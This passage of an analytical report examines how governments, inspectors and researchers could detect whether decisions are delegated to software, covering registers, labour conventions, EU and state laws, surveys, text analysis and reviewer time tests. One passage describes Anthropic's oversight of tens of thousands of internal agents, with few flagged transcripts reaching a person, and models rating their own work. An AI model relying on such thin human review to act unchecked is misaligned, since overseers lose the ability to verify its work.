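Public agencies should be easier to survey than private employers, since a government can order its own departments to report. The United Kingdom does this through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff use its output. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024 and extended it to many of the agencies that deliver public services. The standard applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public.

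Departments were slow to fill the register. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Local councils and police forces take part voluntarily, and departments may withhold information on grounds such as national security. Departments also decide for themselves whether a tool's influence is significant, so an official who considers the software merely advisory has a reason to leave it out.

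United States federal agencies must publish annual inventories of their uses of AI, and 37 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses for 2024. That is about fifty times the British count, but the two counts can't be used to compare how much AI each government used. The British standard calls for a detailed record of tools that affect the public, whereas the American inventories include internal and experimental uses, many of them as harmless as sorting documents.

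Some gaps in the American inventories are deliberate. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses, so the inventories omit some of the most consequential decisions a state can delegate. Other gaps come from carelessness. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

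New York City also has such a register, and state auditors have criticised its reliance on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report, in March 2026, listed a record number of tools. That may mean that agencies use more software, report more of it, or both, so without an independent count the city and its critics can each cite the number in their favour.

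Even an accurate register would only show where to look. A benefits office may report that it uses software to rank claims and that an official makes every decision, and it may believe this. Someone would still have to visit the office to check whether the official opens the claims.

### What Convention No. 193 gives workers and inspectors

The ILO's new convention on platform work starts from the person affected by the decision. De Stefano (2026) gives an early legal analysis in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and had drafted his own convention for the International Trade Union Confederation, so he tends to read the text in workers' favour.

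Article 13 requires platforms to disclose their automated systems to workers and their organisations before the work begins. Platforms must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work. A courier would learn that software allocates orders and can suspend accounts, but the article does not require platforms to disclose what share of suspensions a person examined.

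Article 14 is broader and vaguer. It requires states to ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly and in line with fundamental rights at work, such as freedom of association and a safe workplace. De Stefano takes this to mean that platforms should build these rights into a system from the start, rather than add them once it is already ranking workers.

Article 15 applies after a decision, and only if the worker asks. She can get a written explanation of a significant decision that harms her working arrangements or access to work. If the platform withholds money, suspends or deactivates her account, or ends her engagement, she can also get a review "as appropriate". Both require "appropriate human involvement". In De Stefano's reading, a person must be able to consider the worker's side, examine the facts and reverse the outcome, because software that reviews its own decision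 with the same data will presumably reach the same result. A platform could argue that much less involvement is enough. Spokespersons for employers and workers negotiated this article in private, so there is little record of what they meant by "appropriate".

An inspector under Convention No. 81 can enter unannounced and choose what to examine, whereas a platform courier must first lose her account and then ask the company that closed it for an explanation. That explanation covers only her own case. If an employee approved two hundred suspensions in a morning, each courier might receive a plausible letter, and only someone who collected the letters and compared the times would see the pattern.

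Article 22 could provide an official to carry out inspections, since it requires states to have mechanisms for ensuring compliance with the relevant national laws. States have to decide what that official may examine, and they could do much of this through record-keeping requirements. A state that has ratified both conventions could require platforms to keep a log of automated decisions. Its inspectors could then examine the log under their existing power over compulsory records, at least for workers whom the inspectorate covers.

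Platforms may reply that the log would reveal how their business works, and Article 24(4) requires appropriate measures to protect their commercially sensitive information. De Stefano argues that platforms can't use this protection as a blanket ground for refusing information to workers, authorities or labour inspectorates, and he notes that Mexico's government delegate made the same point during the negotiations. That reading isn't settled, and platforms' lawyers will dispute it. The older convention handles the conflict more neatly by binding the inspector to secrecy.

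ILO Convention No. 193, adopted in June 2026, does not bind any state yet. ILO conventions normally take effect twelve months after the second ratification, so it is very unlikely to be in force before the summer of 2027.

### Union access to software in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales has passed a law that would let union officials look at the software itself. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) amends the state's workplace safety act and defines a "digital work system" as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. Taken literally, this includes a spreadsheet that draws up a staff rota.

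Businesses would have to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that such systems do not endanger workers' health and safety. If software allocates the work, they would have to consider whether this leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination.

The new power of access belongs to entry permit holders, who are union officials allowed to enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach of safety law. They could require the business to give them "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system relevant to the suspected breach. For example, warehouse staff might report that the target on their scanners has risen from 90 to 120 items an hour, and that two people have hurt their backs. A union official could have a manager log in and show how the system sets the target and whether it allows for heavy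 items.

According to the state safety regulator's page on the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, the official would have to give at least 48 hours' notice and no more than 14 days'. The bill that the lower house sent to the upper house contained no such period. A day's notice would have ruined the inspection of the furniture workshop, and here the manager could use the two days to set the target back to 90. But the old setting can survive in a log, whereas an unguarded saw leaves no such record once it is repaired. The inspection therefore depends heavily on whether the business has to keep earlier settings, which the bill did not require. Notice also gives the business time to reach the person who understands the scheduling software, who may work for a supplier in another city.

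The law's purpose also limits what officials can find. They need a suspected breach of safety law before they can ask, so someone must first notice a problem. Software that dismisses people on its own might cause enough stress to count as a safety risk, but software that rejects job applicants would probably fall outside the law.

In April 2026 the power was not yet in force. The Act had received assent on 18 February, but only a few provisions had started, mainly to let SafeWork NSW, the regulator, prepare guidelines on how officials may use the power. It has to consult the public before it publishes the guidelines, and the power can't start until at least a month after publication. The new duties on businesses had not started either, pending the same guidelines.

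### The European Union's three layers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets the clearest limit on AI delegation of any law discussed here. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract. Platforms must also have enough competent staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the authority to override the systems and be protected from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how the systems' decisions affect people.

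The directive also gives outsiders access. Platforms must describe their automated systems to national authorities on request. Courts and competent authorities can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, provided they protect that information. Workers' representatives may call in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Until they do, most of the rules give a courier little to rely on.

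The AI Act applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classes much of the software for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring as high-risk. An employer who uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and must tell workers and their representatives before putting it into use. The employer must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These logs are the European counterpart of the compulsory time register, and would let an authority see some of what a workplace visit could not reveal. Six months is short, however, for a rejected applicant who becomes suspicious only after a less qualified friend gets the job.

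The authorities that supervise the AI Act can demand the supplier's documentation and data and, under strict conditions, the source code. But the Act has a gap similar to the one in New York's law. A supplier may decide for itself that its product does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, and so is not high-risk, provided that it documents its reasoning and the product does not profile people. The authorities can dispute this decision if they learn of it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for employment software from August 2026 to December 2027.

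A third law, the Quality Jobs Act, is still being planned. The European Commission began consulting employers' organisations and unions about it in December 2025, and algorithmic management was among the subjects. Unions hope it will extend protections like those in the Platform Work Directive to all workplaces. Until the EU adopts such an act, a warehouse worker whose targets come from software has fewer rights regarding algorithmic management than a courier who gets orders through an app.

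### Secrets, costs and the case for access

Employers have two main objections to opening their software to outsiders. The first is confidentiality. A delivery platform's rules for allocating orders may make it faster than its rivals, and the screen that shows them may also show customers' addresses or other employees' medical leave. The objection has more force against the New South Wales model than against a public inspectorate, because a union negotiates with the business it would be inspecting. If the union had seen how the company forecasts its need for staff, for example, that might change the outcome of pay talks.

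The other objection is the burden on employers, which draft rules in Illinois illustrate. The state has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions. Under the draft, as the National Law Review describes it, employers would have to notify staff every year and again within 30 days of adopting a new or substantially updated system. The notice would have to name the tool and the decisions it affects, and appear in the languages commonly spoken at the workplace. Employers would have to keep the records for four years. A large company can give this work to its legal department, but a restaurant owner may not know that an update has added AI to her scheduling app.

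Unions argue that workers can't challenge what they can't see. De Stefano, arguing from the unions' side, says that no one can control, audit or correct a system too opaque to explain. Software now sets shifts, pay and the pace of work, which unions have traditionally bargained over, and a union can hardly negotiate a better target if it doesn't know how the current one was set. Workers are also likely to notice changes to a system long before an inspectorate with one official for every ten thousand workers visits.

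The confidentiality objection seems strongest against publication and weakest against inspection by an official bound to secrecy. New York required employers to publish their audits, which gave those with bad results a reason to hide them. If employers had sent their audits to the department in confidence, they would have had less to fear from lawyers searching their websites, but applicants would have learned less. The burden of access also depends on what the law requires. Letting an inspector copy a log that the software already keeps takes little work, whereas a notice in six languages has to be written, translated and kept up to date.

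### What is in force

The table sets out how far each rule had got by the latest date for which its position is clear.

| Rule | What it gives outsiders or workers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Published bias audits and notices to candidates | Enforced since July 2023, with few enforcement actions by mid-2025 |
| Illinois, human rights amendments | Notice that an employer uses AI in employment decisions | In force since January 2026; detailed rules still a draft in June 2026 |
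| EU, Platform Work Directive | Human decisions on account closures; disclosure to authorities | Member states must apply it by 2 December 2026 |
| New South Wales, Digital Work Systems Act | Inspection of software by union officials | Passed; access power not in force in April 2026 |
| ILO, Convention No. 193 | Explanation and review of automated decisions | Adopted June 2026; not yet binding |
| California, No Robo Bosses Act | A human in the loop for dismissals and discipline | Enacted September 2026; applies from July 2027 |
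| EU, AI Act (employment software) | Logs, human oversight, documents for authorities | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU, Quality Jobs Act | Possible rules on algorithmic management | Planned |

Of the laws on private employers in the table, only New York's has an enforcement record long enough to judge, and that enforcement found one problem among 32 volunteers. The laws that go furthest towards limiting delegation or opening the software to scrutiny have not yet been tested against an unwilling employer.

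Some of these laws may never be enforced. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems, assess the risks and tell people when they used AI for decisions such as hiring or dismissal. The state postponed it to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. A judge suspended enforcement before it had begun. In May the governor signed a narrower replacement, so the original law will never be enforced, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

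California, by contrast, has a new No Robo Bosses Act, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. From July 2027, the act will require a "human in the loop" when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. An employer that relied primarily on an automated system will also have to tell the employee so and name a person to contact. An employer that says the supervisor made the decision himself owes no such notice, and the employee will need other evidence to show that the supervisor merely approved the system's decision.

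## What surveys, text analysis, usage records and employees reveal

An employee who suspects that software dismissed her needs evidence beyond her employer's account, and so does a government that wants to know whether a limit on delegation is working. Without an inspection, they can turn to surveys of firms, the wording of published texts, AI providers' records, and people who took part in the delegation or suffered from it. Surveys and text analysis can show a trend across thousands of firms but can rarely identify a particular one. Providers' records could identify a firm, but providers don't publish them by customer. People can also name a firm, but those who know most about the delegation often have a reason to keep quiet.

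### Asking managers

The OECD surveyed 6,047 managers in six countries, using the same questions in each. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that the polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, at workplaces with at least 20 people. Managers answered questions about 15 uses of software, from drawing up work schedules to keeping a performance leaderboard, and a firm with at least one of them counts as a user of algorithmic management. In Japan, 40 per cent of firms met this definition, about half the European rate.

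Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, say only that the software "may include" AI, so a hospital with a twenty-year-old rota program counts. The OECD attributes the high overall rates to this broad definition. The answers about individual uses, which Stan reports, are more informative.

| Use of software | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
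| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Monitor the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |

In Japan, 1 per cent of firms used software to sanction workers. The OECD's summary gives only an average for the six countries, 14 per cent. A rate of 67 per cent in one country, an average of 4 per cent in four others and 1 per cent in Japan produce that figure if each country counts equally: (67 + 4 × 4 + 1) ÷ 6 = 14.

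The headline of Stan's article attributes the gap between the United States and Europe to "the law". The OECD's summary is more cautious and lists regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and talks between employers and unions as possible causes. Some of the gap may also come from how managers answered the survey. More than three-quarters of the American managers said that their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools. This may be accurate, but it could also result from respondents ticking most of the boxes on a list. European managers may prefer not to admit to a practice that could be illegal. In Côte d'Ivoire, parents reported far less child labour than their children did. The OECD survey does not allow a similar comparison because it has no answers from workers at the managers' firms.

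Even a truthful yes doesn't show whether the software makes the decision. "Sanction" covers both a program that docks a warehouse worker's bonus by itself and one that sends her manager a report he may ignore. The managers' worries bear somewhat more directly on delegation. Among those who used such tools, 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said they couldn't follow the software's logic. A manager who can't follow a recommendation is poorly placed to reject it, although he may still do so on instinct.

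### How a new question nearly doubled AI use

Small changes in a survey question can have a large effect on the results. Until autumn 2025, the United States Census Bureau's regular business survey asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", so a dentist who had a chatbot write her advertisements could truthfully say no. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) in Washington. In November the Bureau began asking about AI in "any business function", and the share jumped to 17.3 per cent. It stayed between 17 and 20 per cent until May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

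The change of wording added seven points in two months, and very little of that jump can have been real growth. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the old measure grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, which means that a year of rapid adoption added only four points, from about 6 to 10 per cent.

The choice of what to count matters as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The figure is higher still in surveys of individuals. Allen cites one in which about 41 per cent of people said in November that they used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably worked for firms that had told the Census Bureau they used no AI.

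An American official could therefore have reported AI use in late 2025 as 10, 18, 32 or 41 per cent, citing a respectable source for each figure. Two countries that agreed to compare such figures would first have to agree on the questionnaire. But a survey does track actual use as long as its question stays the same. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9 per cent of firms said at the beginning of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many were using it.

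None of this helps an inspector choose which firm to visit. American law forbids the Census Bureau from passing a firm's answers to enforcement agencies. The rule is sensible, because firms would answer differently if they expected an inspector to read their answers.

### Counting words

Text can reveal AI use even if nobody admits to it, because language models use certain words more often than people do. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used this to estimate the share of AI-generated text, usually written α, in large collections. Their method gives one estimate for a whole collection and doesn't classify individual documents.

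The researchers need two samples for comparison, one of texts from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and one of similar texts that a language model has produced. They count how often words occur in each. Let P(x) be the probability of a sentence x in human writing and Q(x) its probability in AI writing. In a mixed collection, the probability of the sentence is

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

and the estimate is the value of α that makes the sentences actually found in the collection most probable.

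With a single word, the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. Suppose "pivotal" occurs in 1 per cent of the sentences that people write and in 9 per cent of those that a model writes. If it turns up in 2.6 per cent of the sentences in a pile of new press releases, then

α = (2.6 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.2

and about a fifth of the sentences came from the model. In a pile of 10,000 sentences, chance would typically move this estimate by about two percentage points either way. In a single firm's 100 sentences, it would typically move the estimate anywhere between 0 and 40 per cent. The real method uses a great many words and so does much better than this, but it too needs large amounts of text.

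Liang and colleagues applied it to texts from January 2022 to September 2024. The shares are for the end of that period.

| Texts | Number examined | Estimated share from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' press releases | 537,413 | up to 24% |
| Consumers' complaints about financial firms | 687,241 | about 18% |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | nearly 14% |
| Job advertisements | 304.3 million | just below 10% at small firms |

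Growth in AI-assisted writing seemed to level off in 2024. Liang and colleagues suggest that people who wanted to write with AI were already doing so, or that newer models had become harder to recognise. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares new texts with AI samples from a particular time. If later models stop overusing "pivotal", the estimate falls even if AI use keeps rising. The method could also overestimate AI use, since people who read a lot of AI prose may start to write like it.

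The larger difficulty for a limit on delegation is that writing and deciding are separate tasks. A loan officer may study a plumber's accounts for an hour, refuse the loan himself and ask a chatbot to word the letter. Text analysis would count that letter as AI writing. At another bank, software may refuse the loan without anyone reviewing it and send a standard letter that a lawyer wrote in 2015. Text analysis would count that letter as human writing. An agency could therefore look diligent by forbidding its staff to write with AI, even if it left every decision to software.

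The method could produce an estimate for a single company if it publishes tens of thousands of sentences a year, but that estimate would cover only the press office's writing. The decisions that a limit on delegation would cover mostly result in private letters, which researchers cannot collect from a website.

### What AI providers can see

A firm that rents an AI model sends its requests to the provider's computers, so the provider can see what firms ask for. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published summaries of such requests since February 2025 under the name Economic Index. Software sorts a sample of conversations without revealing individual ones. A conversation counts as "automation" if the user hands over the task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends the result back for changes. It counts as "augmentation" if the user and the model work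 on the task together. In the first edition, 43 per cent of use was automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Axios that the distinction between delegating fully and "batting the ball back and forth" was subtle.

Firms mostly reach Claude through its programming interface, or API, which lets their software send requests without anybody typing. One would expect the most delegation there, and in September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business use through the API followed automation patterns, compared with about half on its chat website. However, in the March 2026 edition of its report, which covers a week in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation in the API data had fallen sharply, though API tasks were still far more likely than chats to consist of a single instruction.

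Firms may have started to supervise Claude more closely, but Anthropic's counting method may also have contributed to the fall. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had come to supply a large part of the API traffic. The agent breaks a job into many small requests, and the index labels each as a separate task. An engineer who gives one instruction and leaves the agent to work can thus add dozens of tasks to the statistics. If the index counted jobs instead of requests, the share of automation might well be different.

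For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided by itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The software therefore affects how much people delegate, and a firm could change its level of delegation considerably by moving staff from one program to another.

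The API figures cover only requests that reach Anthropic directly, so they leave out firms that get Claude through a cloud company or use another provider's models. A firm can also download an open model and run it on its own computers, where no provider can see how it is used. That costs money and takes some skill, but a firm with something to hide would have the most reason to do it.

The provider also cannot see what happens to a case after its model has answered. If a bank uses software to send the model the plumber's accounts and ask whether to refuse the loan, the index records one instruction and one answer, whether an officer then spends an hour on the file or accepts the answer at once. Long conversations are no better evidence of human judgment, because an officer can discuss a case with a chatbot 13 times and then do whatever it suggests.

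Unlike a survey or a word count, a provider's records could identify a firm, because the provider knows which account pays for the requests. But if the bank rents its loan software from a supplier, the requests arrive under the supplier's name. Anthropic publishes only totals, and a provider that reported its customers to an inspectorate would soon lose some of them. To get these records, an authority would need legal power over the provider, which may well be in another country.

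### A company that rates its own delegation

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development its own model does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

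Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and over 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Hardly any other employer has quantified how far it has delegated a kind of work to AI, so the index is the closest available measure to the one a limit on delegation would require.

The raters were Anthropic's own models. The record of a coding session shows what the engineer typed but not what she worked out with a colleague, so a model rating the session may credit the AI with her idea. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The result also depends on how the company divides its research into tasks and weights them, just as a bank's share of delegated decisions depends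 on whether it counts the number of loans or their value in euros.

Like the levels on the older scales, AL4 doesn't show whether the supervisor examines the work before accepting it. Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people can read very little of the work. About 30,000 agents are active at any time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks all their actions before they take effect and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a person.

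Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked, counting only agents that people used interactively. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Such figures can be used to calculate the maximum amount of human review without guessing what a reviewer was thinking. If an employee's agents produce twenty hours of reading a week and she has only ten hours to read it, she can't read more than half. Few employers keep such records, and outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of its own.

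Staff surveys are an alternative to having models rate the work, and Anthropic used one in a February 2026 risk report. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and reviews companies' safety claims, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR (2026) criticised the number of people asked, the coarseness of the questions and how they were framed. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates from such surveys.

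METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check that autumn. METR had a high level of access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that this had happened and which findings depended on the missing material. Labour inspectors must also keep trade secrets under Convention No. 81, but they, not the employer, decide what goes into their reports.

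A single assessment in October also can't confirm a rise between February and August. Somebody outside the company would have to apply the same method at regular intervals. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor such figures. Until those evaluators publish some, the only series on how much AI research a company has delegated to AI comes from the company itself.

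### Why employees keep quiet

A furniture worker who has to stay until nine at night has good reasons to complain, because she loses sleep and may also lose money if her employer doesn't pay her for the overtime. The inspectorate can keep her name secret. A loan officer who lets a chatbot decide his cases has little reason to report it, since he gets home early and would be reporting his own conduct.

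Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. More than half of the employees who used AI admitted to hiding their use of it and presenting its output as their own work. About two-thirds said they had relied on its output without checking it. These figures depend on people admitting to the behaviour, so the true shares may be higher, as the list experiment with Ivorian cocoa farmers suggested for child labour.

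One reason people hide their AI use is fear of what colleagues will think. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with about 4,400 participants. Compared with participants who imagined doing a task with ordinary software, those who imagined using an AI tool expected others to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell their manager. Other participants did judge employees who got help from AI more harshly. The penalty was weaker where AI clearly suited the task, and managers who often used AI themselves didn't hold it against job candidates. The employees were invented, and people may be kinder to a colleague they know. The stigma will probably fade if AI becomes as ordinary as spreadsheets, but an officer whose duty is to examine each case will still have a reason to hide that he isn't doing so.

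Some firms instead press employees to use AI. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists interviewed people at 58 firms that use Claude. Five of the firms had pushed out employees who refused to use AI, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Employees at such firms may well claim to use AI more than they do. Anthropic chose the firms for variety among its own customers, so five out of 58 is weak evidence about employers in general. Still, a survey of employees could understate delegation in some offices and overstate it in others, depending on what managers want to hear.

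The same interviews include the case of a company that introduced automated approval to double the output of its expert reviewers. The reviewers resisted so firmly that the company's leaders considered offering them gift cards. People whose skill the software replaces know how the decisions used to be made and stand to lose from the change, so they are a good place for an inspector to start looking for a witness.

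Employees who don't operate the software often know little about it. In a Finnish survey described by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about its algorithms, or felt they could influence how it used them. Laws that require employers to notify staff may help, but a warehouse worker notified only that the firm uses scheduling software may still not know whether anyone checks the schedule.

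### Rejected applicants

People affected by a decision have the strongest reason to complain about it but usually the least evidence. Derek Mobley, an American job seeker, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. He applied for one shortly before 1 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions and says its customers make them.

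The time of that e-mail is a rare outward sign of delegation, since few recruiters read applications so late at night. It doesn't prove that AI was involved, because a simple filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence also works at night, and a person may have set that filter after careful thought. A firm can also remove the sign by delaying its rejections until office hours.

In May 2025 a federal judge let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim together with other applicants over 40. A group case like this can help detect delegation because the applicants can compare thousands of outcomes and the court can order the supplier to produce its records. But such a case takes years, and it concerns discrimination. An applicant whom software rejected without bias, and without a person reading the application, would have no grounds to sue unless a law also limited the delegation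 itself.

### What whistleblower law covers

An employee inside the firm could supply the missing evidence if the law protected her from dismissal. The newest American law on AI whistleblowers, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers staff at developers of the most powerful models whose job is to assess or manage the gravest safety risks. They may report breaches of the act and dangers of catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A personnel clerk who knows that nobody reads the rejected applications is not covered and has to rely on California's general labour code, which protects employees who report a breach of any law to a public authority. From July 2027, when the No Robo Bosses Act applies, she could report breaches of its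 rules on dismissals.

The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of data protection law, so it already protects a bank employee from retaliation for reporting that software alone refuses loans, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, though there will be little to report about hiring software until the duties for it apply in December 2027. The directive even protects job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment.

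These laws do little to protect the officer who signed two hundred refusals without reading them. The directive forbids the bank to punish him for reporting, but he remains liable for what he did before he reported. He is the best-informed witness to AI delegation, but without an assurance like the one Australia gives exploited migrants who have breached their visas, he has good reason to claim that he read the files.

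## How an inspector could test whether people still decide

An officer who signed two hundred refusals unread will probably say that he read them, and his employer may well believe him. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found this problem when it examined employers' use of recruitment software. British law treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers thought their managers were involved enough, but the evidence indicated that in practice the software was making the decisions.

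An inspector therefore needs tests that don't rely on what people say about their own work. The simplest needs only two numbers.

### Hours and cases

The inspector divides the time that reviewers worked by the number of cases they signed. Suppose four reviewers at a bank work 140 hours each in a month and sign 10,000 loan decisions. The time available for each case is

4 × 140 × 60 ÷ 10,000 = 3.36 minutes

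The four reviewers' total of 560 hours is a maximum, because it assumes that they never go to a meeting or answer the phone. The inspector then times a few competent people as they read similar files. If a proper reading takes 15 minutes, the reviewers could have read at most 2,240 of the 10,000 files, so more than three-quarters of the decisions went out without a proper reading.

The average can hide large differences between cases. The ICO often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the answers of candidates with low scores. In its example, a manager studies the candidates whom the software marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. If the bank's reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 applications that the software recommends approving, they have 13,600 minutes left for the 9,000 it recommends refusing, or about a minute and a half each.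 An inspector with access to a log should therefore calculate the time for refusals separately.

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published figures of this kind about Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna's software checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is one the company accepts for the diagnosis. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. The system is more than a decade old and doesn't need AI. Company documents showed that over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

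One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Working eight hours a day for 40 days and doing nothing else, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim. An inspector could therefore have detected the practice by counting signatures, even without a log of how long each file was open.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews happen after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could deny claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the practice as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

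The time test can't show whether Muney is right about that. An average of 1.2 seconds rules out any real examination of most files, but an unexamined denial may still be correct. The denial that opens ProPublica's article was wrong. An outside doctor found that the $350 blood test had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid for it.

A firm can try to pass the time test by adding hours. It might list people who spend their days on other work as reviewers. The inspector can check this against the payroll and the time register, which she may be examining for unpaid overtime anyway. The firm might also employ real reviewers who keep each file open for a quarter of an hour without reading it. This is harder to detect, but by paying for that time the firm gives up most of the saving that would let it undercut its competitors.

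### What reviewers change

The override rate measures the results of review rather than the effort put into it, so it can mislead badly on its own. Suppose 2 per cent of the software's recommendations are wrong and two reviewers each handle 10,000 files. The careful reviewer finds and corrects every error, while the careless one reads nothing and rejects 2 per cent at random to look busy. Both override about 200 recommendations, so their override rates are the same.

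| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, wrong recommendations | 200 | about 4 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | about 196 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 0 | about 392 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 2 per cent, but the careless one leaves the bank with almost twice as many wrong decisions as the software would have made alone. Override rates are also unreliable for comparing firms, because a rate near zero may mean that the software is excellent or that nobody reads the files, and a high rate may only mean that the software is poor. If the authority set a minimum rate, careless reviewers would know how many files to reject to meet it.

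The inspector can tell the two reviewers apart by looking at which recommendations they rejected. She has an independent expert decide twenty of the rejected files again. The expert will agree with the careful reviewer about all of them, and with the careless one about none or one. She needs a record of the rejections to do this. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit guidance, tells organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. The reasons are weaker evidence than the decisions, since a reviewer can easily have a chatbot write them.

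A reviewer who never rejects the software's recommendations leaves no rejected files to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends also auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, and requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Auditing agreements takes much more work, because errors are rare. If 2 per cent of the accepted recommendations are wrong, the expert must re-decide about 150 files to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, which takes a full working week at 15 minutes a file.

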